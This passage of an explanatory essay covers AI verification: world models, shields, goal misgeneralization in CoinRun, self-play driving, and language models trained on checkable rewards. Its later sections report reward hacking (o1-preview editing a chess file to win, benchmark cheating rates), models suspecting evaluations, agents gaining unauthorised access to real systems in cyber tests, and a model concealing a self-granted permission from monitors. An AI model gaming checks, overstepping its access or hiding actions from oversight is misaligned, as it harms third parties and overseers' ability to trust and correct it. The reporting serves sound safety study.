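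*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes rules about a system's outputs from rules about what those outputs cause. A verifier can check that a robot never chooses "forward" on certain sensor readings by analysing the network alone. To check that the robot never injures anyone, the verifier also needs a model of what happens after the robot moves. Even a perfect proof can't show that someone chose the right rule, and the same is true of tracing requirements in aviation software.

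### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to build such models of the world and use them to prove things about AI systems, without having to understand how the systems themselves work. The group of 17 includes the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Clark Barrett, who also worked on *Reluplex*. In their proposal, a "guaranteed safe" system comes with a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, and a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification in that model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

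They argue that testing alone can't provide enough assurance for dangerous systems, and they compare the situation to early bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but the failure rate later fell below 0.4% per decade as engineers came to understand the theory.

The world model is easy to supply for a board game, since the rules are complete and exact. Engineers have also written adequate models by hand for some aircraft controllers. For more complicated settings, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could write models as readable programs, which human experts would audit. Their most ambitious suggestion is to prove that a model follows from the laws of physics. They acknowledge that even this would not be enough to tell whether a molecule is poisonous, which also depends on facts about human cells.

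The obvious objection is that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the guarantee can allow for errors in the model. Suppose a proof shows that a policy stays safe for n steps in the model, and the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step. The policy then stays safe in the real world with a probability of at least:

(1 − ε)ⁿ

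If ε is one in 10,000, this gives 90% for 1,000 steps but only 37% for 10,000. A system that runs for years would need an extremely accurate model. Someone would also have to determine ε, and doing so by observation presents the same difficulty as establishing a very low failure rate by testing.

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model should include a set of possible human behaviours instead of one exact prediction, and that the proof should hold for all of them. This is sound, but it can make the system very cautious. If the set includes pedestrians who step into the road without warning, the verifier might approve a car only if it drives at walking pace.

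They also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated plans that endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because a planner can correct its mistakes along the way and needs only one plan to succeed, while a guarantee has to cover everything relevant that might happen. The planner's own model may also be as unreadable as any other network.

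The software engineer Zac Hatfield-Dodds criticized the proposal in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written by a co-author of the proposal, counts the talk among the two most substantive critiques. Hatfield-Dodds objects that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because developers would still have to convince others that the world model matches the real world. He would prefer them to spend the time working out directly what could go wrong.

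Dalrymple and colleagues answer part of this well. Every claim that a system is safe depends on assumptions about the world, and writing down a world model at least lets other people examine them. But moving the problem to the model helps only if the model is easier to check than the policy. It probably is for a robot arm inside a fence, where engineers can measure nearly everything that matters. For a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, the model would have to predict what millions of people do with the chatbot's answers, and checking those predictions would be at least as hard as checking the chatbot.

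### Putting a guard around the policy

Engineers can also leave the policy unproved and put a small program, which researchers call a shield, between the policy and its environment. The shield blocks any action that would break the rule, so engineers only have to prove that the shield works. The code that removes AlphaZero's illegal moves is an example.

Suppose the lidar robot moves at most 0.5 metres between decisions, turns on the spot, and measures distances to within 0.1 metres. The shield replaces "forward" with "stop" whenever the measured distance ahead is less than 0.7 metres. If the shield lets the robot go forward, the true distance must be at least 0.6 metres, so at least 0.1 metres will remain after the move. The robot therefore never hits a stationary obstacle that its lidar can measure. This proof holds for any policy, so it still holds after developers retrain the policy.

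The proof also relies on a world model, though a very small one. It assumes that obstacles stand still, the brakes work and the lidar can detect whatever is ahead, so it doesn't cover the glass door, which lidar can miss.

It also depends on the robot being able to stop. An aircraft in flight can't, so its shield has to intervene before the aircraft reaches a position where every remaining action is dangerous. That requires predicting several moves ahead, which raises the same difficulties as proving things about whole journeys. Marzari and colleagues note that researchers have demonstrated shields mainly in small settings with a limited number of separate states and actions.

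A shield works only for rules that a simple program can check. A few lines of code were enough to stop KataGo from passing too early, but a shield against its mistakes with rings of stones would have to evaluate Go positions better than KataGo does.

A shield also doesn't make the policy competent. In a crowded corridor, the robot might keep choosing "forward" while the shield keeps stopping it, so it obeys the rule but never reaches its destination. If developers add the shield only after training, each intervention can put the policy in a situation it never learned to handle. They can train the policy with the shield in place, but it may then learn to rely on being stopped, which would make it more dangerous if the shield failed.

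## What happens when the system leaves its training world

A shield can stop a robot from driving into a wall, but the robot still needs a policy that works in its environment. This requirement is unusually easy to meet in board games. The rules of chess cover everything that can happen on the board, so a program that trains on those rules plays its matches in the same world.

### What people doubted in 2018

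Soon after AlphaZero appeared, several researchers argued that its success depended on this closed world. Bratko's short paper *AlphaZero* (2018) pointed out that the program's games have small boards and simple, known rules, which allow almost unlimited practice by simulation. One of his counterexamples was a tracked robot with no accurate simulator, so every trial took time and wore out the robot. Another was medicine, where new cases of a disease arise only naturally.

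Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) collected similar doubts. Chelsea Finn, who worked on robot arms at Berkeley, said all the results came from settings that a computer can simulate perfectly. A game also has a clear goal, whereas a self-driving car has to arrive promptly, obey the law and weigh risks to human life. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos said skill in writing such goals helps separate great machine-learning researchers from average ones. Noam Brown, who helped build a superhuman poker program, thought most researchers were neglecting hidden information.

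Later programs have largely resolved the doubt about hidden information. In early 2018 no program could beat the best players of StarCraft II, a war game in which players see only the areas around their own forces. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached grandmaster level in 2019, although it first learned from human games. Ataraxos has since beaten a four-time world champion at Stratego without learning from human games.

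The doubt about simulators is only partly out of date. As Stein (2018) explained in *DeepMind's AlphaZero and The Real World*, AlphaZero has to know exactly what the board will look like after each move, and a robot in an unfamiliar building can't know the equivalent. MuZero later learned its own model for looking ahead. Some driving programs now choose their actions without any search, so they need a simulator only for training, but no simulator of a city is perfect.

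The doubt about clear goals remains. Nobody has written a complete score for good driving, and trained policies still exploit the gaps in the scores people do write.

### Many policies with the same training score

Even a correct score may not determine how a policy behaves in situations that never occur in training. Training raises the average score over the situations that do occur, and what the policy would do in other situations doesn't affect that average.

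Suppose a program plays a video game in which a coin worth 10 points always lies beside a wall at the end of the level. Its value estimate is a simple sum:

value = a × (wall nearby) + b × (coin nearby)

Each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Training has to find a and b.

| a | b | Wall and coin together | Wall alone | Coin alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
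| 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

All three versions are exactly right on every training level, so a million more levels of the same kind would not distinguish them. Only the third is right when the coin is away from the wall.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on new data of the kind it trained on. One of their examples is an epidemic forecast. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at roughly this rate:

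growth rate = β − 1/D

β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease, and D is the number of days they stay infectious. Growth of 0.1 a day fits β = 0.2 with D = 10 and β = 0.5 with D = 2.5 equally well. In the standard model, about 15% of the population has the disease at the peak in the first case and about 2% in the second. The early data can't show which forecast is right, so the program's arbitrary starting guess for D determines which forecast it gives.

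D'Amour and colleagues then trained 50 image-recognition networks that differed only in their random starting point. On ordinary test pictures, their average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated pictures, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Some networks lost more accuracy than others, which would not be expected if pixelation had simply made the task harder. A network's accuracy on ordinary pictures also barely predicted its accuracy on damaged ones.

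The same problem appeared in networks that detect eye disease in photographs of the retina. The probabilities from two networks trained by the same procedure were about equally reliable for the four types of camera used in training, but clearly not for a fifth type.

These networks learned from labelled pictures, so they are only indirect evidence about rules-only training. But the argument about averages doesn't depend on where the training examples come from, and video-game experiments have shown the same effect in programs that learn from a score.

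### The coin at the end of the level

In the game CoinRun, a character runs from the left of each level, past monsters and other obstacles, to a coin at the far right. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to measure how well programs play levels they were not trained on. A computer can generate any number of different levels, but in the original game the coin is always at the far right.

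In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a program on such levels, giving it 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. They then moved the coin to random places that the character could reach. The program still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. The program keeps its abilities in the new situation but behaves as if it had a different goal. The score was right throughout, unlike in Wiener's bottle factory, where somebody wrote down the wrong goal. The researchers consider goal misgeneralization potentially more dangerous than plain incompetence, because a capable system pursuing the wrong goal can do much more harm than one that gets stuck.

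The behaviour fits both "go right" and "go to the wall". To separate them, the researchers built levels with an end wall that the character could pass through. The value estimate was highest just before the wall, but the program kept going through the wall in all 114 cases where it got that far. Apparently the policy had learned to go right, while the value estimate had learned to respond to the wall. In a separate test on 950 images, whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to the value estimate.

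*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat of the experiment in which the trained program collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. A trivial program that moves or jumps to the right at random collected it in 55.50%, so the trained program evidently just happened to run into most of the coins it collected. Langosco and colleagues compared their program with a policy that could not see the coin. Their program missed the coin somewhat less often, so the coin may have had a little influence.

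The fault is easy to repair once someone knows about it. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the program to find coins anywhere else too.

Other games needed more variety. Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and it learned to go to the corner. It kept relying on the location until training had spread the cheese over quite a large area. In a similar maze, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, had to put the cheese away from the corner in about 10% of the training levels to prevent this.

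They also prove that a few such levels may not be enough. If the cheese has moved in one level out of a thousand, a mouse that ignores the cheese loses at most 0.1% of the available score. Training never reaches the exact optimum, and if it stops within 0.1% of the optimum, it may produce a mouse that ignores the cheese.

Their remedy is to choose training levels by regret:

regret = best possible score on the level − the policy's score on the level

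A mouse that always runs to the corner has high regret on levels where the cheese is elsewhere. A second program looks for levels with high regret and repeats them, so the revealing levels become common in training even if they started out rare. In the corner maze, every version of this method that the researchers tried worked when only 1% of the original levels were revealing. The most advanced version worked in all three games at every nonzero proportion they tested, down to one in 100,000.

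That version used an exact solver to compute the best possible score. In a more complicated game with keys and chests, the same search used an estimate of the best score and did worse than ordinary random training. The method also needs a simulator that can produce the revealing situations and a score that is correct in those situations. Developers of a driving system can't assume they will have either.

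### The reality gap

The reality gap is the difference between the simulated world a system was trained in and the world where people use it. Training rewards whatever works in the simulator, including behaviour that works only because the simulator is wrong. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) gives a simple example from a project to train a driving system for the streets of Tartu, Estonia. In early experiments, the simulated cars took sharp curves at speeds no real car could manage, because the simulator put no limit on the tyres' grip.

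The usual remedy, besides fixing such errors, is to vary the simulator at random so that the policy can't rely on any one version of it. Researchers call this domain randomization. Sisask and colleagues gave each simulated car a different amount of grip and multiplied its steering by a factor between 0.9 and 1.1:

actual steering = factor × chosen steering

They did the same for acceleration. The policy could not observe these factors directly. If the steering factor is 0.9, a policy that chooses a steering angle of 10 degrees gets 9, and if it makes no correction, the car gradually leaves its lane. A policy that keeps adjusting to where the car actually goes can manage with any factor in the range.

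The variation proved crucial when the policies were moved to CARLA, a more realistic simulator in which steering has more complicated effects. Policies trained without it steered too much or too little and made no meaningful progress in CARLA. Moving to a second simulator is a useful test before moving to real streets, but the second simulator has its own errors.

Random variation prepares a policy only for the differences its designers chose to include, within the ranges they set. It doesn't prepare the policy for objects missing from the simulation. Sisask and colleagues left light poles out of the information given to their policies, and in CARLA the cars sometimes hit the poles. Random variation also can't correct a bad score, and, as the maze experiments show, it may fail even when it includes the right situations if they are too rare. Wider ranges can also make a policy perform worse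 in ordinary conditions. A driver that must cope with ice but can't detect it will have to drive slowly on dry roads too.

Engineers can also measure the gap between simulation and reality and make it smaller. *Champion-Level Drone Racing Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes how Kaufmann and colleagues trained a racing program called Swift in simulation, recorded flights of the real drone, and added the differences they found in its sensors and movement to the simulator for further training. Swift then flew a real drone against three human champions, won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time.

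This is strong evidence that a policy can cross the reality gap and still perform at the highest level. But the race took place on a known course, and Kaufmann and colleagues warn that the system may fail if its surroundings look different from those it was prepared for. A race also has a clear winner. City driving lacks these advantages and involves many other people.

### Learning to drive without human examples

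Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a driving policy at Apple without human driving data. The policy drove 1.6 billion km, or 9,500 years of driving, in their simulator, Gigaflow, in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. They estimate a cost of less than $5 per million km, which puts the whole run under $8,000.

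Up to 150 cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians share each simulated town, and one network controls them all. The score rewards reaching a destination and penalises collisions, running red lights and harsh acceleration, among other things. Each road user has its own random weights for these terms, so some are cautious, others tend to run red lights and a few will drive against the traffic. The network receives the weights of the road user it is controlling but not those of the others, so it has to learn to deal with drivers it can't predict.

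The researchers then tested the policy on three established benchmarks without further training, and it beat the best specialised program on each. They examined every collision in the two benchmarks that use recordings of real traffic:

| Benchmark | Scenes | Collisions | Causes, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan | 1,118 | 15 | 9 faulty starts or sensor noise, 4 pedestrians who did not react, 2 other drivers who broke traffic-light rules |
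| Waymax | 44,097 | 187 | 104 unavoidable actions by other vehicles, 78 scenes that began with a collision, 5 avoidable mistakes |

In the researchers' own simulator, the policy drove more than 3 million km on average between incidents, compared with the figure they cite for American drivers of about 829,000 km between police-reported crashes. But every other road user in that test was a copy of the policy, with weights that put safety first, and the researchers had reduced the random disturbances. The Waymax scenes each cover less than 100 metres and total under 4,410 km, so five avoidable collisions amount to at least one every 900 km. The scenes are short and often busy, so that rate would not apply to ordinary trips. Still, the 3 million km figure does not show how the policy would do in traffic it does not control.

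Cusumano-Towner and colleagues state that all their work on the policy took place in simulation and that claims about the physical world have to wait. The policy also received the positions of nearby vehicles directly instead of having to find them in camera images. However, the benchmarks based on recordings included hidden objects and wrong or missing traffic-light data, so they partly tested how the policy handles imperfect sensing. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) goes further by training drivers on simulated camera images.

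#### Driving among strangers

Self-play creates a risk on the road because all the drivers in training follow the same policy. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues trained simpler self-play drivers and measured how often they caused collisions. The rate was close to zero when they drove among copies of themselves. It was about ten times as high among vehicles that followed standard hand-written rules, and it did not steadily improve over 100 billion steps of training. The rate was highest among replayed human drivers, although this is a harsh test because recorded drivers can't brake to avoid a collision. Distelzweig and colleagues think that Gigaflow's mixture of driving styles addresses the problem effectively but takes a lot of resources.

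Sisask and colleagues tried to reproduce Gigaflow's approach on a map of Tartu, with networks a tenth of the size and much less training. Their drivers scored between 17 and 30 out of 100 on the CARLA tests, where Gigaflow had scored between 92 and 99. Smaller networks and shorter training may explain much of the difference, but some of the failures came from the score.

In the training simulator, a car loses points if it crosses a stop line while the light is red, but the line covers only the lane entering the junction. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations in CARLA. About 84% came mostly from a difference in definitions, because the car had already crossed the line when the light changed. In the other 16%, the car swung into the oncoming lane and drove round the end of the line, which its training had never penalised.

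The drivers had also developed their own way of deciding who goes first. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a stop line. The cars never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the encounters. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed its behaviour in only one encounter. The drivers' convention works as long as both are copies of the same policy, but a human on the main road will expect the other car to wait.

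Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, describe such habits as "alien driving conventions incompatible with people". They add 30 minutes of human driving to self-play, and the resulting policies coordinate with recorded human drivers not used in training. These policies no longer learn from the rules alone, but using human data may be the sensible choice wherever a convention is arbitrary. Physics doesn't determine who should go first at a junction, so simulation alone cannot show what people in Tartu have agreed on.

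A better score could also help, if someone can write it. Sisask and colleagues suggest an extra penalty for driving through a junction on a red light, but they have not found a general procedure for checking whether a car has given way. They conclude that their drivers still collide and leave the road too often for real traffic.

### Noticing that a situation is unfamiliar

No simulator covers everything, so operators would like a system to detect when its training no longer applies and hand over control. The value estimate is an obvious candidate for a warning signal. In Gigaflow, it works for familiar dangers, such as taking a corner too fast or standing in front of a moving vehicle.

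The value estimate is much less reliable when the situation is new. In CoinRun it was high at the end wall whether or not there was a coin, and KataGo's estimate of its winning chances was not a useful warning of ring attacks. A network calculates a value for any input, but training has corrected those values only in situations that occurred during training. The value does not show how many similar situations the network was trained on. In the earlier example, the version with a = 10 and b = 0 gives a bare wall the same 10 points as a wall with a coin.

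Comparing several networks can reveal some of these cases. The three versions in that example give the bare wall 10, 5 and 0, which suggests that training did not determine the answer. D'Amour and colleagues describe such groups, called ensembles, as effective tools for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

Their own figures also show the limits of using disagreement as an alarm. They tested the 50 image networks on photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings. On average, two networks disagreed on 51% of these photographs and on 24.5% of ordinary pictures of the same kinds of object. An alarm that went off whenever two networks disagreed would miss about half of the unusual photographs and go off for a quarter of the ordinary ones. Larger groups and finer measures of disagreement should do better, but networks can agree and still be wrong. Each network was right about only 26% of the unusual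 photographs, yet pairs agreed on 49%, so both networks gave the same wrong answer for at least 23%.

An ensemble does not help if every network in it learns the same shortcut. Langosco and colleagues trained their CoinRun program from several random starting points, and it behaved the same way each time. The programs in an ensemble of this kind would probably all have run past the coin.

A detector that looks for novelty itself can raise false alarms, because unfamiliar situations are often harmless. AlphaZero constantly meets new chess positions and usually plays them very well. Even rare false alarms add up. The drivers in Tartu choose an action ten times a second, so one false alarm per 10,000 decisions would interrupt the journey about every 17 minutes. The detector could also miss a CoinRun level with the coin in the middle, because all its parts are familiar.

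After an alarm, a fallback has to take over, and it needs enough time to act. A car can often slow down and stop, although stopping in a freeway lane is itself dangerous. A human can take over only if the warning comes early enough.

Distelzweig and colleagues avoid relying on the network's confidence. In their combined system, a hand-written planner proposes 15 ways to continue at each step and checks them for collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress. The learned policy takes over only if all 15 fail, and the system then simulates the policy's preferred actions for one second before choosing among them. The table shows scores out of 100 in traffic with a mixture of driving styles:

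| System | 1,000 difficult scenes | 1,000 random scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written planner | 24.6 | 61.1 |
| Learned policy | 51.5 | 59.9 |
| Combined system | 56.7 | 68.5 |

The combination did better than either part alone, and engineers can state exactly when control switches between the rules and the learned policy. Its checks assume that other vehicles will keep a constant speed, so they can approve a manoeuvre that becomes dangerous if the car ahead brakes. The design also reverses the usual fallback arrangement, because the readable rules handle routine driving and the learned policy, whose behaviour is harder to predict, handles the situations the rules can't solve.

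## Language models trained on automatically checked tasks

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are now trained partly in much the same way as game programs. The developer sets a problem, a fixed procedure checks the answer, and training makes successful answers more likely. This score is a checkable reward, because running a test or comparing two numbers requires no human judgement. Most of the argument about advance verification also applies to these models, since nobody writes down the strategies they learn. But unlike AlphaZero, they don't start from nothing, and testing them raises a problem that Go programs don't.

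### R1-Zero

The best-known example is R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in January 2025. DeepSeek started with V3-Base, a model with 671 billion weights that had learned to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Developers would normally show such a model many worked examples next. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains that DeepSeek skipped this step and went straight to the following cycle:

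1. The model receives a question, with instructions to write out its reasoning and then give a final answer.
2. It writes a group of separate answers to the same question.
3. A fixed procedure gives each answer one reward for being correct and another for following the format.
4. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely.

The size of the adjustment depends on how an answer compares with the rest of its group:

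advantage = (answer's reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

Suppose the model writes eight answers in the right format and two are correct. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, none is better than the others, so the model learns nothing from the question.

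R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). It reached 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of many answers to each question. The model's answers also grew longer during training. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes how it began to reconsider what it had written, often with phrases such as "wait" or "alternatively". The reward contained no term for reconsidering, so the model learned this strategy in the same sense that AlphaZero learned its openings.

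R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and switched between languages. A reward for the final answer does little to make the reasoning readable to humans. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that, for the later R1 model, DeepSeek added thousands of examples of conversational reasoning and a further stage of training to make the model more helpful and less harmful.

### Absolute Zero

People still had to collect R1-Zero's questions and answers. *Absolute Zero* (2025) presents a method in which a language model sets its own tasks. Each task is built around a short program. If the program doubles a number and adds 3, it can supply three kinds of task:

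| Kind of task | The model receives | The model has to find |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | The program and the input 5 | The output, 13 |
| Abduction | The program and the output 13 | An input that gives 13 |
| Induction | The pairs 5 → 13 and 1 → 5, with a description | A program that fits |

In the first half of each round, the model looks at some earlier tasks and proposes a new program and input. A computer runs the program to find the output. It rejects programs that use unsafe operations, give different results when run again, or do not run. For induction, the model takes an existing program and writes new inputs and a description. In the second half, the model tries to solve the tasks, and the computer checks its answers by running code.

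The same model earns rewards for solving tasks and for setting useful ones. If it solves a task in a fraction s of its attempts, the reward for setting that task is:

reward for setting = 1 − s if s is above 0, and 0 if s is 0

A task the model solves one time in four therefore earns 0.75, while tasks it always or never solves earn 0. This keeps the tasks near the limit of what the model can do.

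Training a coding model with 7 billion weights this way raised its average score on a set of mathematics and programming benchmarks from about 40% to about 50%, higher than similar models trained on tens of thousands of problems that people had selected. It improved more in mathematics than in programming, even though all its training tasks were about programs. As in self-play, the model largely produces its own training tasks, so an assessor has no list of them to inspect beforehand.

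### What the models bring from human text

"Zero" has a weaker meaning in these two names than in AlphaZero. AlphaZero could begin with random moves because even a random game ends in a result. A language model with random weights would produce gibberish, so every answer would be wrong, and comparing the answers within each group would give it nothing to learn from. V3-Base could already solve about one AIME problem in six before it received any reward.

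Before a language model is trained with checkable rewards, it has already learned many habits from human text, which includes examples of people checking their work, bluffing and cheating in exams. The training then strengthens whatever habits earn the reward. AlphaZero's builders could list all the chess knowledge they had built into it on about a page. No such list exists for a language model, so an assessor who knows exactly what the checker rewards still knows only part of what shaped the model.

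The human text can also make a model easier to predict. The self-taught drivers in Tartu invented their own convention about who goes first at a junction, whereas a language model was trained on text that describes the human one. People can also give it instructions in ordinary words, though it is hard to know when it will follow them.

### Passing the check without doing the task

A checker examines only some of what people want. Suppose the task is to write a program that recognises leap years, and the checker tries 2000, 2023 and 2024. At least three programs pass:

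| Program | 2000 | 2023 | 2024 | 1900 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the full calendar rule | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Says yes if the year divides by 4 | Yes | No | Yes | **Yes** | Yes |
| Says yes only for 2000 and 2024 | Yes | No | Yes | No | **No** |

The check doesn't cover the last two columns, and the answers in bold are wrong. The second program contains an ordinary mistake. The third doesn't attempt the task, but it earns the same reward as the correct program, and training will make all three more likely. This is another case of underspecification, like the coin beside the wall. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets the reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task.

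More tests would catch both faults here, but a model that can use a computer may still pass by finding the answer key or changing the program that marks its work. The US standards agency NIST calls it "solution contamination" when a model solves a test with information it was not meant to have. Anyone who treats the resulting score as a measure of ability will overestimate the model.

In an experiment that TIME reported in February 2025, Palisade Research told seven language models to win against Stockfish, a chess program far too strong for any of them. OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1 sometimes tried to hack the game unprompted. In one losing position, o1-preview wrote that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly", and edited the file that recorded the pieces' positions. Older models tried such tricks only after the researchers nudged them. Even a novice can be sure that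 an ordinary chess program won't cheat in this way, but can't be sure of that with o1-preview.

Cheating rates now vary widely between models. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results for 25 scenarios in its Frontier Hazard Tracker. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of cases, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

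Even a 0.8% chance of cheating is high for a system that works all day. If an agent had 100 independent opportunities to cheat and took each with that probability, it would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once. Gray Swan makes a similar point and says developers should aim for a rate very close to zero.

Cheating rates are quite different on another benchmark, CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports rates of 11% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for the next-best model. Opus does well on both benchmarks, so comparisons between models may hold across benchmarks better than the rates do. Buyers can't use either rate to predict cheating in their own work, because it depends on how often that work offers an easy way to cheat and what the model would gain by it. Mantas Mazeika, who helped create CheatBench, says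 that simple instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes help.

### When a model suspects a test

Calculations based on test records assume that a system behaves the same way in a test as in the same situation in use. This assumption is safe for AlphaZero, because its input describes the position and contains no clue about whether the game is a test. A language model's input is text, which can reveal that the situation is a test, for instance by including an invented company or a temptation that is a little too convenient.

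The UK government's AI Security Institute found that in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation. The Chinese news site Ifeng reports this figure in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). It also reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts.

Because the model considered the possibility that it was being tested in 96% of test runs, the tests provide little direct evidence about how it behaves when it suspects nothing. The 96% doesn't measure how much misbehaviour the tests missed, since a model can consider that possibility without believing it, and might behave no differently if it did believe it. But suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the runs in which it has no suspicion, and never otherwise. If it is suspicious in 96% of test runs, testers would see misbehaviour in 0.04% of them.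 If it is suspicious in only 10% of real tasks, it would misbehave in 0.9% of them, more than twenty times as often.

All of those numbers except the 96% are invented. Testers can't easily replace them with measurements, because they would need to know how the model behaves when it doesn't treat the situation as a possible test, and they lack a test realistic enough to show this. Running more tests of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of how the model behaves in those tests.

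### When a model takes real systems for a test

The opposite mistake can do direct harm. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the assessment, Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment was misconfigured and the connection was real.

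The testers had predicted that the model would act only on practice targets, relying on the test environment to contain it. When containment failed, the remaining safeguard was the model's own judgement about what was real. In the earliest incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 raised the possibility of an unrelated victim in only 1% of its reasoning passages, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*. Anthropic was less worried about this case than the other three, partly because the model had first tried eight times to abandon the task.

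A false instruction from the testers clearly contributed, but Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also blames motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Either trait would make the model's conclusion that "this is only a test" unreliable when that conclusion suits the task.

To look for other cases, Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts, but missed some in which the model had internet access. It then searched 481 million, examined 9.2 million of them more closely, and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The relevant failure rate is how often a model oversteps when it has both a cybersecurity task and a real internet connection. Four in 481 million doesn't measure that, because the search deliberately included many runs unrelated to cybersecurity.

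In a separate set of tests, AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions outside the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. This 21% rate is for one model with its cybersecurity safeguards turned off. With so few runs, the true rate for that test could reasonably lie between 11% and 35%.

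Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training had improved them or they had recognised that they were being evaluated, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Good behaviour in the test fits both explanations, but they lead to opposite predictions about how the models will behave in real use.

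### Reading the reasoning and asking questions

So far language models look harder to judge than game programs, but their written reasoning provides evidence that a Go program does not. KataGo's value estimate gave no useful warning of a ring attack, and nobody could ask the program for its reasons. o1-preview wrote that it did not have to win fairly before it edited the file, so someone reading its reasoning at the time could have stopped it.

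Developers now use this evidence routinely. A second language model, called a monitor, reads an agent's actions, and often its written reasoning, and flags anything that looks wrong. AISI used a monitor to study cheating in its cybersecurity tests, and treats the rates it found as lower limits because the monitor may miss cases. Reading the reasoning can distinguish kinds of failure that look the same from the actions alone. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that in this study GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then carried them out, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself.

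Investigators can also question a copy of the model afterwards. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 about the system it had attacked, 79% of the answers described the system as a purpose-built practice target. The other 21% described it as a real machine that was part of the exercise. None said that the owner was probably an outsider. These answers match the model's reasoning during the incident and suggest a mistaken belief rather than a plan to harm someone, though a model's account of itself can be wrong.

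Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that an early version of Mythos Preview gave itself a permission it should not have had, removed the traces, and described this as harmless tidying. Anthropic's researchers used a tool that translates a network's internal activity into words, and its output described the same step as a clean-up "to avoid detection". Anthropic called such cover-ups extremely rare. The case shows why researchers need to check a model's explanation, and that they sometimes have a way to do so.

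The evidence from written reasoning is getting weaker. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some of them faster than they had expected. 凤凰网 gives the main results:

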